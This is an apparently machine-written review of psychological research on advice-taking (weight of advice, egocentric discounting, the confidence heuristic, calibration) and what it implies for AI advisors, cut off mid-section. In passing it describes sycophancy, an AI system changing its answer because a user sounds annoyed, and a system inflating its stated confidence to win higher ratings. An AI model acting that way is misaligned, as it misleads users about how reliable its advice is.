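# What Research on Advice-Taking Implies for AI Advisors That Waver or Commit

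## How advice-taking is studied and measured

Advice-taking is how people use someone else's opinion when they make a judgment or decision. Psychologists have run experiments on it for three decades, mostly with numerical questions and human advisors. Their findings now matter for conversational AI systems, which people consult about symptoms, contracts and travel plans. Such a system can give one answer and stand by it. It can also qualify the answer, drop it when the user objects, decline to advise, or lay out several options and leave the choice to the user. Research on advice-taking supplies most of the tools for testing which of these helps the user decide well.

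An advisor can be judged by influence, trust, and the quality of the resulting decision. Influence is how far the advice moves the recipient, and trust is the recipient's belief in the advisor's competence and good will. An advisor can do well on one measure and badly on another, as when one who gives a wrong answer with great confidence is influential and trusted but makes the decision worse.

### The judge-advisor system

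Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, which researchers usually credit to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). One participant, the advisor, gives an opinion, and another, the judge, makes the final decision. In the standard version, the judge answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. The researcher compares the two answers to see what the advice changed.

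Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a simple version with thirty students as judges and fifteen questions about the dates of historical events. In the published sample trial, the judge first estimates that the Suez Canal opened in 1905. In the second phase, the judge sees that estimate again next to the estimate of "advisor K", 1830, and gives a final answer. For each question, the computer picked the advice from fifty estimates that other students had given earlier. The judges didn't learn the correct answers during the experiment, but they earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

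The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that two towns are 200 kilometres apart, hears an advisor say 300, and settles on 230. The weight given to the advice is (230 − 200) / (300 − 200), or 0.30. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. In Yaniv's study the mean weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

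The formula gives no weight when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, even though hearing someone agree may make the judge more certain. Judges also sometimes move away from the advice, or past it, which gives a weight below 0 or above 1. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) ran three studies in which people estimated the number of coins in a glass. They followed common practice by treating exact matches as missing data and rounding weights outside the 0 to 1 range, up to about 4 percent of answers, to 0 or 1. This does little harm in a coin-counting task, but it would do more in a study of an advisor that mostly agrees with people.

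### How much weight advice deserves

Whether a weight of 0.27 is too low depends on how good the advice is. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a systematic bias and a random error. Averaging two estimates shrinks the random error, because one person's overestimate often offsets the other's underestimate. The Suez trial is an unusually favorable example. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge was 36 years late and advisor K was 39 years early. Their average, 1867.5, is off by a year and a half. A judge who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would have answered 1885, which is still 16 years late.

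When both estimates err on the same side of the truth, averaging them is as accurate in the long run as picking one at random. When the truth lies between them, averaging is more accurate, so over many questions it never does worse than picking at random. If two people are equally accurate and unbiased, and their errors are independent, averaging halves the mean squared error and reduces the typical error by about 29 percent. This gain depends heavily on independence, because averaging the estimates of two people who read the same wrong article gives the same wrong answer.

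People are rarely equally accurate, and then a straight average is no longer best. If the judge puts weight *w* on the advice, the final estimate has an error variance of (1 − *w*)² times the judge's variance plus *w*² times the advisor's. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest expected squared error:

best weight on advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

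In the example of the two towns, suppose the judge's errors on such questions have a standard deviation of 100 kilometres and the advisor's have one of 50. The variances are then 10,000 and 2,500, so the best weight on the advice is 10,000 / 12,500, or 0.80, and the judge should have answered 280. Over many such questions, a weight of 0.80 gives a typical error of about 45 kilometres. The typical error is 50 if the judge adopts the advice whole, 56 if the judge averages the two estimates, and 72 at the judge's actual weight of 0.30.

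However, the judge has to know who is more accurate. A judge who gets the ratio backwards and uses a weight of 0.20 has a typical error of 81 kilometres, much worse than plain averaging, which requires no such knowledge. Averaging is therefore a good default for a judge who knows nothing about the advisor. Any honest sign of the advisor's accuracy on the question at hand is also valuable for this reason, and stated confidence may be such a sign.

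When two people are equally accurate, though, giving the other's advice too little weight sacrifices less accuracy than one might expect. Under the same assumptions, a constant weight of 0.27 still cuts the typical error by 22 percent, against 29 percent for averaging. Yaniv and Milyavsky report that in Yaniv's earlier work, one opinion from a randomly chosen fellow student improved accuracy by about 20 percent. The close match is partly luck, since real errors are not fully independent and real weights vary from question to question, but the size of the loss looks about right.

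### Egocentric discounting

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, explained advice-taking through two concepts, the reputation an advisor acquires and egocentric discounting. Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion more weight, relative to advice, than its accuracy justifies. Giving advice little weight does not by itself prove egocentric discounting, because a judge who knows more than the advisor should stay closer to their own first estimate. The evidence comes from groups, such as students advising other students, in which the judges cannot all be better than their advisors but nearly all act as if they were.

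*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives the broadest estimate of the effect, pooling 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, judges moved 39 percent of the way towards the advice. They moved 32 percent of the way when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality, such as expertise. No other factor tested had an independent effect on the overall weight of advice, and the judges' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

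Bailey and colleagues compare these figures with 50 percent, the best weight when judge and advisor are equally accurate. They concede that this standard is low for an apparent expert. If the expert's error variance is half the judge's, the best weight is 67 percent, so a judge who moves 48 percent of the way toward the advice is still underweighting it. Judges give hardly more weight to an advisor they know nothing about than to one whose description suggests poor advice. The team treats those two weights as equivalent, though the low-quality description had a modest effect in their combined model (p = 0.037).

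The true weights may be lower still. The tests could not rule out publication bias, and one correction for missing studies lowered the weight for high-quality advisors from 48 to 41 percent. Scoring every move away from the advice as zero also raises the averages. The finding that perceived quality matters but actual accuracy does not is weaker than it sounds, because the team could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35 percent of the results.

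Discounting also depends on the kind of question. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice from neutral advisors a weight of 35 percent when a question had a definite answer and 55 percent when the answer was subjective or uncertain, as in stock forecasts or ratings of a service. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 studies and found weaker evidence of discounting when people choose between options than when they estimate a number. In one task, participants forecasting whether a share price would rise or fall relied on their advisors more than the advisors' track records warranted. People who ask an AI system which laptop to buy may therefore respond to advice quite differently from people who estimate distances.

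### What an average weight can conceal

An average weight on advice of 0.30 can come from ten judges who each move 30 percent of the way toward the advice, or from seven who ignore it and three who adopt it completely. If judges and advisors are equally accurate and err independently, the first group cuts its typical error by about 24 percent. The second group gains nothing, because the three who adopt the advice replace their own estimates with equally accurate ones.

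Real data look like a mixture of these patterns. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three studies and found three clusters of answers in each, at a weight of 0, at 1 and in between. They model the process in two steps. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. In one of the reanalyses, an apparent preference for advice from algorithms came entirely from the first step. People were more likely to adopt an algorithm's answer outright, but those who compromised did not move further towards it.

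In a 2026 conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. Studies and individuals differed widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. If a more assertive AI advisor raises the average weight people give to advice, researchers still need to check how, because the average can rise by the same amount whether a few refusers become adopters or everyone moves slightly closer to the advice. Only the second change captures the benefit of combining two opinions.

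### Why people discount advice

Yaniv proposes that judges discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Someone who remembers why they thought of 1905 has evidence for that date, but only the advisor's number in favour of 1830. The more knowledgeable students in his study discounted advice more, as this explanation predicts. But Wang and Du point to experiments in which judges discounted advice even though they had almost no evidence for their own answers.

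In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that participants tended to average two other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when one of the two estimates was their own. Participants received identical feedback on past accuracy in both situations. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither unequal access to the reasons behind the estimates nor an inflated view of oneself adequately explains the difference.

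Another possible explanation for discounting is anchoring, in which people start from their own number and adjust too little. Wang and Du object that discounting also occurs when judges see the advice before the question and so have no number of their own to anchor on. They add that many judges either do not adjust at all or adjust fully, which does not look much like gradual adjustment from a starting point.

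Their own proposal combines confidence in oneself with a lack of trust in the advisor. In the first of their three studies, the two ratings together accounted for about half of the variation between people in the weight of advice. Blurring the photographs of the coins made judges less confident and raised the weight from 0.36 to 0.45. Describing the advisor as trained rather than untrained made a much larger difference, 0.51 against 0.20. But the trained advisor's estimates really were more accurate, so judges may have responded to the advice as well as to the label. The "very confident" judges in the first study rated their confidence at only 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6, which makes the claim of overconfidence less convincing than the claim of low trust.

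Kämmer and colleagues list further possibilities. People may not appreciate how well averaging works. They may also resent advice they did not ask for, dislike losing control, or fear looking incompetent.

Discounting may also be a sensible habit applied in the wrong setting. Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that people whose advisors sometimes mislead them do well to favour their own information, and that they carry this default into laboratory experiments where the advice is honest. In one of Jaquiery's experiments, two advisors generated their advice in exactly the same way, but participants were told that one of them might sometimes steer them away from the correct answer. Even for advice they judged honest, participants gave that advisor a weight of 0.48 and the other 0.67. The experiment had only seventeen participants after exclusions. It shows at most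 that people adjust their discounting to an advisor's motives, and it cannot show where the habit came from.

These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about AI. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should give more weight to a system that explains its answers. If they discount it because they suspect the adviser's motives, an explanation may do little to persuade a user who thinks the system serves the company that built it.

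### Five ways to answer one question

An advisor has much more room for style when answering an ordinary question than when giving a numerical estimate. For example, a traveller with a nine o'clock flight might ask an AI system whether to take the 5:45 train or the 6:15.

| What the system does | How it might answer |
|---|---|
| Commit | "Take the 5:45." Asked whether it is sure, it keeps the recommendation. Told that the 5:45 does not run today, it reconsiders. |
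| Hedge | "Probably the 5:45, though I don't know how long the security queue will be." |
| Reverse | "The 6:15 is fine," and then, a message later, "Take the 5:45 instead." |
| Abstain | "I can't see today's timetable or the queues, so I can't advise you on this one." |
| Present balance | "The 5:45 gives you a wide margin. The 6:15 gives you another half hour in bed and a tighter connection." |

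An advisor can waver by hedging, which marks an answer as uncertain, or by reversing, which replaces the answer with a different one. Whether a reversal is a fault depends on its cause. An AI system that changes its recommendation because a traveller mentions a suitcase to check in is using new information. If it changes the recommendation because the traveller sounds annoyed, it is showing sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

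An AI advisor can also hedge and commit at the same time. "Take the 5:45, I'm about 70 percent sure it's the better choice" gives one recommendation and a probability, and the system can stick to that recommendation until it gets new evidence or a better argument.

A system can firmly recommend a precaution even when the event it guards against is unlikely. Suppose the chance of missing a flight is 15 percent with the later train and 2 percent with the earlier one, the 5:45. The earlier train is the right choice for anyone to whom a missed flight is more than about eight times as bad as losing half an hour of sleep, because it cuts the risk by 13 percentage points. The system can say "take the 5:45" without qualification and give the 15 percent in the next sentence. It can also commit to a best guess that is less than 50 percent likely. If a bird has a 40 percent chance of being a chiffchaff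 and a 15 percent chance of being each of four other species, the best one-word answer is "chiffchaff."

Stated probabilities can fail through poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If an advisor is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. An advisor who attaches "70 percent" to every answer and is right 70 percent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the number doesn't help the user decide which answers to double-check. An advisor who gives 99 percent for every correct answer and 90 percent for every wrong one has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high, but a user who noticed the pattern could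 identify all of them.

Users discriminate well when they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers cannot distinguish these errors from good judgment using the average weight of advice alone, so a study of decision quality also has to record whether the advice was correct.

### From a number on a screen to a conversation

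Kämmer and colleagues describe the typical experiment as one in which a judge receives an estimate from an anonymous advisor, decides within minutes and has no past or future relationship with them. Judges and advisors rarely converse. In 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, they interacted only through a computer, and just two datasets involved a face-to-face meeting.

A conversational AI system answers in free text, so it can give reasons, which most laboratory advisors cannot, and it can express the same recommendation with very different degrees of confidence. Researchers often cannot compute a weight of advice for these exchanges, because the user asked before forming an opinion and there is no first estimate to compare with. The lack of a first estimate may also affect behaviour. Kämmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who had not made their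 own estimate ended up closer to the advisor's than people who had. Most AI users also ask for advice, while many experiments give it to people who did not request it. Both differences suggest that an AI system's users will discount its advice less than students discount advisor K.

*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) found in three experiments that advice on some questions improved judges' unaided first estimates on later questions of the same type, particularly when the advice was good. In one experiment, the questions were about distances between European capitals, where an advisor's figures can teach a judge roughly how large such distances are. People who use the same AI advisor repeatedly may become better or worse at judging for themselves, and the weight of advice on any single question does not measure that change.

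The description of the advisor was the strongest influence Bailey and colleagues found on how much weight people give to advice, but a chat window reveals little about an AI advisor's reputation. Users may know the product's name, but they usually see no record of how often it has been right about train connections or drug interactions, and its prose can be just as fluent when the answer is a guess. They therefore have to judge the advice largely from the reply itself, including how sure it sounds.

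## How an advisor's stated confidence changes its influence

When people can't check an advisor's record, they tend to assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004) called this the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. Relying on it can be sensible or harmful, depending on where the advisor's confidence comes from.

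### The confidence heuristic

In each of Price and Stone's three experiments, college students tended to prefer an extreme, overconfident financial advisor to a moderate, reasonably well calibrated one. Both advisors were fictional and estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. Wake Forest University's press release about the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), describes two advisors who called the same number of 24 stocks correctly. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

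A call counts as correct here if the advisor gave more than a 50 percent chance to what then happened. If a stock rises, an advisor who gave it a 65 percent chance of rising and one who gave it 90 percent have each made one correct call. In the third experiment, the advisors' confidence still affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made.

An investor who only wants to know whether a stock will rise or fall loses nothing by hiring the extreme advisor, because both advisors predict the same direction. The exaggeration matters when the decision depends on how likely the rise is. Suppose a purchase gains £100 if the stock rises and loses £400 if it falls, so buying is worthwhile only if the chance of a rise is above 80 percent. If such stocks rise 65 percent of the time, an investor who follows the extreme advisor's estimate will buy them and lose £75 per purchase on average,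 a loss the moderate advisor's estimate would have prevented.

Keren and Teigen suggest another reason for the preference: extreme probabilities separate the possible outcomes more sharply, which is appealing when the question is yes or no (cited in Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013, *Cheap talk and credibility*). That may be part of the explanation, but Price and Stone also found that confidence made advisors seem more knowledgeable, which a liking for clear answers doesn't explain as easily.

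Price and Stone wrote the advisors' confidence into their materials, whereas earlier judge-advisor experiments mostly let real advisors say how sure they were. In one experiment, Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) compared five possible influences on whether judges matched an expert's answer: trust, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, a prior relationship, and the judge's power to set the advisor's pay. Trust and confidence both correlated with matching, but only confidence was a significant predictor in a stepwise regression. Because this method adds variables one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction, it can drop a real influence that overlaps with a stronger one, so the result doesn't show that trust was irrelevant.

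Sah and colleagues point out that confidence often correlated with accuracy in this earlier work, so judges may have been right to rely on it. In the experiments of Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), advisors also earned money when the judge was correct, and both sides knew this, so advisors had a reason to report their confidence honestly. Many professional advisors earn money when clients take their advice, whether or not it is right, so their confidence deserves less credit.

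### When confidence deserves weight

Under ideal conditions, probability theory gives an exact answer to how much an advisor's confidence should count. Take a tenant who is 60 percent sure that a landlord must return a deposit. The tenant's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An advisor disagrees and is 70 percent sure that the landlord may keep it, which puts the advisor's odds for the tenant at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If the advisor is calibrated, reasons from independent evidence, and would have started at even odds without that evidence, the tenant should multiply:

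new odds = judge's odds × advisor's odds

Multiplying 1.5 by 0.43 gives odds of 0.64. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, so the tenant should now be about 39 percent sure of getting the deposit back. If the advisor had been 95 percent sure, the advisor's odds for the tenant would have been 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the tenant's confidence should have dropped to about 7 percent.

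The multiplication follows from calibration. When a calibrated advisor says "95 percent for the landlord", the landlord is right 19 times for every time the tenant is. If landlords and tenants are right equally often overall, that statement is 19 times as likely when the landlord is right as when the tenant is. Bayes' rule then divides the tenant's odds by 19.

For a choice between two possible answers, the confidence heuristic is to go with whoever is more confident. This is the best available policy when all the conditions hold, but they can fail in several ways.

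An overconfident advisor gets too much weight. Suppose the tenant is 80 percent sure that a claim will succeed, and the advisor is 95 percent sure that it will fail but is right only 70 percent of the time when expressing that much confidence. If the tenant discounts the advice correctly, their confidence should fall to 63 percent, and they should still expect to succeed. If they take the advice at face value, their confidence falls to 17 percent, and they give up a claim that was more likely than not to succeed.

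The calculation also changes if both people start from a known base rate. If landlords win 80 percent of such disputes, both estimates already include that fact, and multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing the product by the tenant's base-rate odds, 1 to 4, corrects this. A tenant who is 60 percent sure and hears 95 percent for the landlord should then be at 24 percent rather than 7.

A user's estimate and an AI system's are especially unlikely to be independent, because users often type in all their reasons before they ask. If the system is calibrated and its probability reflects both those reasons and its own knowledge, that probability is already the combined answer. Suppose the tenant is 60 percent sure of winning and the system, given all the tenant's reasons, estimates 70 percent. The combined answer is then 70 percent, and multiplying the odds would wrongly raise it to 78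 percent.

Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people average numerical forecasts but treat verbal ones as evidence that adds up. Two forecasts of 60 percent leave them near 60 percent, while two forecasts of "likely" push them towards "very likely". If the forecasts rest on independent evidence and the base rate is 50 percent, two forecasts of 60 percent should combine to 69 percent. People don't seem to do this arithmetic, but those given verbal forecasts are closer to the right method. Averaging is better if both forecasters read the same report.

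### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated how hesitant an advisor sounds from how uncertain the advice itself is, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. An advisor who says "I'm not sure, but the Cubs will win" sounds hesitant about a definite prediction, while one who says "There is a 57 percent chance that the Cubs will win" states an uncertain prediction without hesitation.

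The blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) describes the procedure of the first six studies. Online participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. They received advice on each game, supposedly from a different person each time. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from well-calibrated betting markets. The researchers varied how certain the advice was and, in all but one study, separately varied how confident the advisor sounded.

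Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). The table shows how the main wordings compared with a flat prediction.

| Wording | What it changes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but the Cubs will win" | Manner | Lower |
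| "I am very confident that the Cubs will win" | Manner | Higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Content | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Content | Higher |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | Content, put as the advisor's own confidence | About the same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | Content | No lower |
| "The teams will score between 197 and 217 points" | Content | No lower |
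| "The Cubs will probably win" | Content | Lower |

The effect of "I am not sure" was large. The low rating for "probably" is odd, since "more likely to win" means almost the same thing. Perhaps "more likely" sounds like a comparison of two teams and "probably" like a speaker backing away from a prediction, but that is a guess. The low rating shows that manner and content are hard to separate in ordinary speech, where one word can affect both.

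When participants made their own predictions, they were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. In the last two studies, they chose between two advisors and strongly preferred uncertain advice. When the first advisor gave a definite prediction and the second gave an approximate probability, 82.4 percent chose the second. When the researchers swapped the two kinds of advice, only 16.2 percent chose the second.

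A difference in design may explain why Price and Stone's students, by contrast, preferred the more extreme advisor. Price and Stone compared one probability with another, while Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared a probability with a flat prediction. In a laboratory study, Gaertig and Simmons found that uncertain advice did better relative to certain advice when the stated probability was larger. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that participants viewed figures such as 73 or 85 percent more favourably than figures close to 50, apparently because the higher figures seemed more informative. People may like high probabilities and still distrust a flat prediction about a baseball game, which fans know to be uncertain.

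The 2018 paper's studies show that an advisor gains little by turning 57 percent into "will win", but they don't rule out a gain from turning 57 percent into 85, since a listener who can't check the number can't tell an informative forecast from an inflated one. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. Any such incentive lasts only until listeners discover the errors, because people do penalise advisors for misplaced confidence.

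The result also may not apply in other settings. People don't expect certainty about a ball game, but they may expect it from a doctor or a tax adviser. INSEAD Knowledge reports the researchers' warning that a hiring manager who is already convinced by a candidate may prefer to hear that this person is "definitely" the best.

Some listeners reverse the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. This is hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the extreme advisor. The newer paper also found that people take variation in an advisor's confidence as a sign of expertise, so an advisor can seem more expert by being less confident on average but more variable. This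 cue is reasonable because good discrimination requires such variation, but an advisor could fake it by varying its stated confidence at random.

### From rating advice to using it

A high credibility rating doesn't guarantee that an advisor will be influential. Sah and colleagues note that researchers had seldom compared advisors' credibility with their influence, and they expected the correlation to be well short of perfect.

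Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, therefore measured whether people actually followed advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made a numerical forecast, saw an advisor's forecast, and then usually chose which of the two to submit for a bonus. In two studies they revised their own forecast instead, which made it possible to calculate the weight of advice. Ten studies were about sport, one was about Covid-19 deaths, and in the other participants predicted how many of 100 survey respondents had certain preferences, such as politics over sport.

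Some participants saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others saw the same guess with a confidence interval, which is a range with a stated chance of containing the answer, such as "a 75% chance that the two teams will score between 30 and 60". The interval made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The remaining study found a difference of about one percentage point in the other direction, which was well within chance.

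Adding an interval to the advisor's forecast increased its influence only slightly. In the sports studies, people chose the forecast about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. In the survey study, the share rose from 35 to 41 percent. In the Covid-19 study, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52. These effects were much smaller than egocentric discounting, the tendency to favor one's own judgment over advice. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, people chose the statistical model's forecast 30 percent of the time without an interval and 33 percent with one, although the model was more accurate than they were.

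Intervals mostly affected people whose own forecast fell outside the range. For these people, the effect was significant in eight of the eleven studies where researchers could separate the two groups. In one baseball study, adding an interval raised the share of choices that matched the advisor's number from 46 to 59 percent among people outside the range, but only from 26 to 28 percent among people inside it. In the Covid-19 study, people inside the range gave the model's forecast less weight when they could see the interval (0.37) than when they could not (0.43). This would fit with people using an interval to check whether their own answer is plausible. However, these analyses were exploratory, and in the survey study the interval raised people's opinion of the advisor's accuracy without lowering their opinion of their own.

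The extra influence helped or hurt depending on how good the advice was. In that baseball study, the advisor's forecasts were random numbers, and participants' own forecasts were more accurate. Adding an interval still raised the share who followed the advice from 31 to 35 percent, which made the final answers worse. In another baseball study, people followed good advice more often than random advice, by about 8 points. Adding an interval raised their use of both by a similar amount, so it didn't help them tell the two apart.

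The survey study's design implies that its 95 percent intervals were also misleading. The advisor's guess was equally likely to be exactly right, 5 too high, 5 too low, 11 too high or 11 too low. The intervals extended at most 10 either side of the guess, so they contained the truth only about 60 percent of the time. Participants still found them persuasive, because they received no feedback that would have exposed the problem.

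That study also compared 75 percent intervals with 95 percent intervals and found no difference in how often people followed the advice. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may care more about seeing that an advisor has considered uncertainty than about how much there is. The comparison can't really show this, because a 75 percent interval from 50 to 62 and a 95 percent interval from 46 to 66 describe almost the same uncertainty about a guess of 56. A rational judge would also have treated them alike. A better test would keep the confidence level fixed and change how much the advisor knows.

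### Wording a recommendation

These findings favour a reply such as "I recommend A; I put it at 65 percent" over both "A" and "I'm not sure, but probably A". The first reply gives a direct recommendation and expresses the uncertainty as a number. The last combines the two wordings that lowered ratings in the 2018 studies, and a user could reasonably take its "probably" to mean anything from 55 to 90 percent.

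A number also lets the user calculate how much to change their mind. A user who is 60 percent confident in B, on evidence independent of the advisor's, should be about 55 percent confident in A after hearing a calibrated 65 percent for A. That is a good reason to look for more information if the choice matters. If the advisor just says "A" and the user reads that as 95 percent, the same calculation gives 93 percent for A, and further checking seems unnecessary.

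The exact phrasing may matter slightly. "I put it at 65 percent" resembles the "I am 57% confident" format, which participants rated about the same as a flat prediction. "There is about a 65 percent chance that A is better" resembles the format they rated higher. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) also found the impersonal form more credible, as its title indicates. But the impersonal form can make a personal judgment sound like a measured frequency. When the 65 percent is an AI system's own estimate, "I put it at" describes the number more accurately, and people seem to rate it no worse than a flat answer.

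The reply should also make clear what the number refers to. "I recommend asking for the clause to come out; I put the chance that a court would enforce it at 65 percent" is clear. If the system says only "Remove the clause, 65 percent", the user can't tell whether 65 percent is the chance that a court would enforce the clause or the chance that removing it is the right decision.

The advisors in these studies were people or statistical models making forecasts, so experiments with AI systems are needed to learn whether users respond the same way when a chatbot hedges. Choosing a system's wording by user ratings alone is also risky. If users prefer a stated confidence of 85 percent to one of 65 percent and can't check either, they will give higher ratings to a system that inflates its confidence.

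## How people learn whether an advisor's confidence is deserved

Someone who consults the same advisor repeatedly can compare its stated confidence with how often it is right, which in principle exposes unearned confidence quite quickly. Suppose an advisor says "95 percent" every time, and the user doesn't know whether it is calibrated (right 95 percent of the time) or overconfident (right only 70 percent of the time). An error is six times as likely from the overconfident advisor (30 percent against 5), so each error multiplies the odds of overconfidence by six. A correct answer is only slightly more likely from the calibrated advisor (95 percent against 70), so it takes almost six correct answers to cancel one error. A user who starts at even odds and finds three errors in ten answers should put the odds of overconfidence at about 25 to 1.

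An advisor who says "60 percent" should lose much less credibility from an error than a more confident advisor, because even a calibrated advisor gets 40 percent of such answers wrong. If an overconfident advisor would get half of them wrong, one error multiplies the odds that the advisor is overconfident by only 1.25.

### Confident advisors caught in an error

In two experiments on testimony, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes the second experiment, in which participants judged two witnesses to a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they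 were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

The mistake had nothing to do with the accident. Participants apparently took it as evidence of how well each witness's confidence generally matched their knowledge, which is reasonable if that match is fairly consistent for each person. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed, and concluded that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration, then rely on that evidence instead.

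This is hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's finding that students preferred an overconfident financial advisor even though they could see how the stocks had performed. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because noticing that a single confident statement was false takes less effort than comparing a long list of probabilities with a list of outcomes.

Their own first study made the comparison easy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs by spreading probabilities over ten-pound bands. One of four fictional advisors, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, then named a single band. For the first five photographs, the advisor also gave a confidence level, and participants saw the true weight afterward. Two advisors were confident, averaging 95 percent, and two were unconfident, averaging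 30 percent. In each pair, one advisor was right all five times and the other was wrong all five times. For the last five photographs, the advice was always correct but came with no confidence level or feedback, so the researchers could see how long the earlier impression lasted.

Confidence helped advisors who had been accurate, but confident advisors who had been wrong received low credibility ratings. These errors made the overconfidence obvious, because an advisor whose 95 percent confidence was justified would be wrong five times in a row only about once in three million attempts. An advisor who claims 95 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time is much harder to catch, because they have about a one in six chance of getting the first five answers right.

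### Confidence as a commitment

Confidence may commit speakers to what they say, which would give listeners a better reason to trust it than the assumption that confident people know more. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, start from the problem that speakers can abuse communication, so listeners need some reason to accept what they hear. A speaker can provide one by committing to a message, which means accepting a penalty if it proves unreliable, either a direct one, such as a refund, or a loss of reputation. On this account, a more confident statement commits the speaker more, and confidence backfires when it proves misplaced.

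The threat of losing influence deters an advisor from overstating its confidence only if listeners find out when it is wrong. Suppose that overstating gains the advisor one unit of influence per answer, that it loses ten units when caught in a confident error, and that 30 percent of its answers are wrong. If listeners learn every outcome, the expected loss is three units per answer, which is more than the advisor gains. If they learn one outcome in ten, the expected loss is only 0.3 units, so overstating increases its influence. The advisor breaks even when listeners learn one outcome in three.

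In their second study, Sah and colleagues withheld feedback on the advisor's accuracy or made it costly to get. Confident advisors then kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an advisor was, the less interested participants were in buying that advisor's performance data. This is understandable, since a check seems less necessary when the advisor sounds sure. But it means that confidence discourages people from checking whether it is deserved, including those with overconfident advisors, who would benefit most from checking.

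Advisors aren't fully candid even when they know the outcome will show whether they were right. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert who wants to seem well informed and whose reputation depends on both the report and the eventual outcome. Such an expert typically prefers not to report truthfully, and can credibly communicate only part of what they know. For example, a doctor might have weak evidence that a patient has a rare disease. A common illness is still more likely, so naming it is safer for the doctor's reputation, and the patient never hears about the evidence for the rare disease.

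### Agreement in place of accuracy

People who never learn whether advice was right can still compare it with their own opinions. In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) propose that people judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them, and give more weight to agreement on questions where they were already confident. They tested this with virtual advisors in a perceptual task. When the participants' and advisors' judgments were independent, participants learned how accurate and well calibrated the advisors were, with or without feedback.

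The arithmetic shows why this works. On a question with two possible answers, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of agreement is:

chance of agreement = (user's accuracy × advisor's accuracy) + (user's error rate × advisor's error rate)

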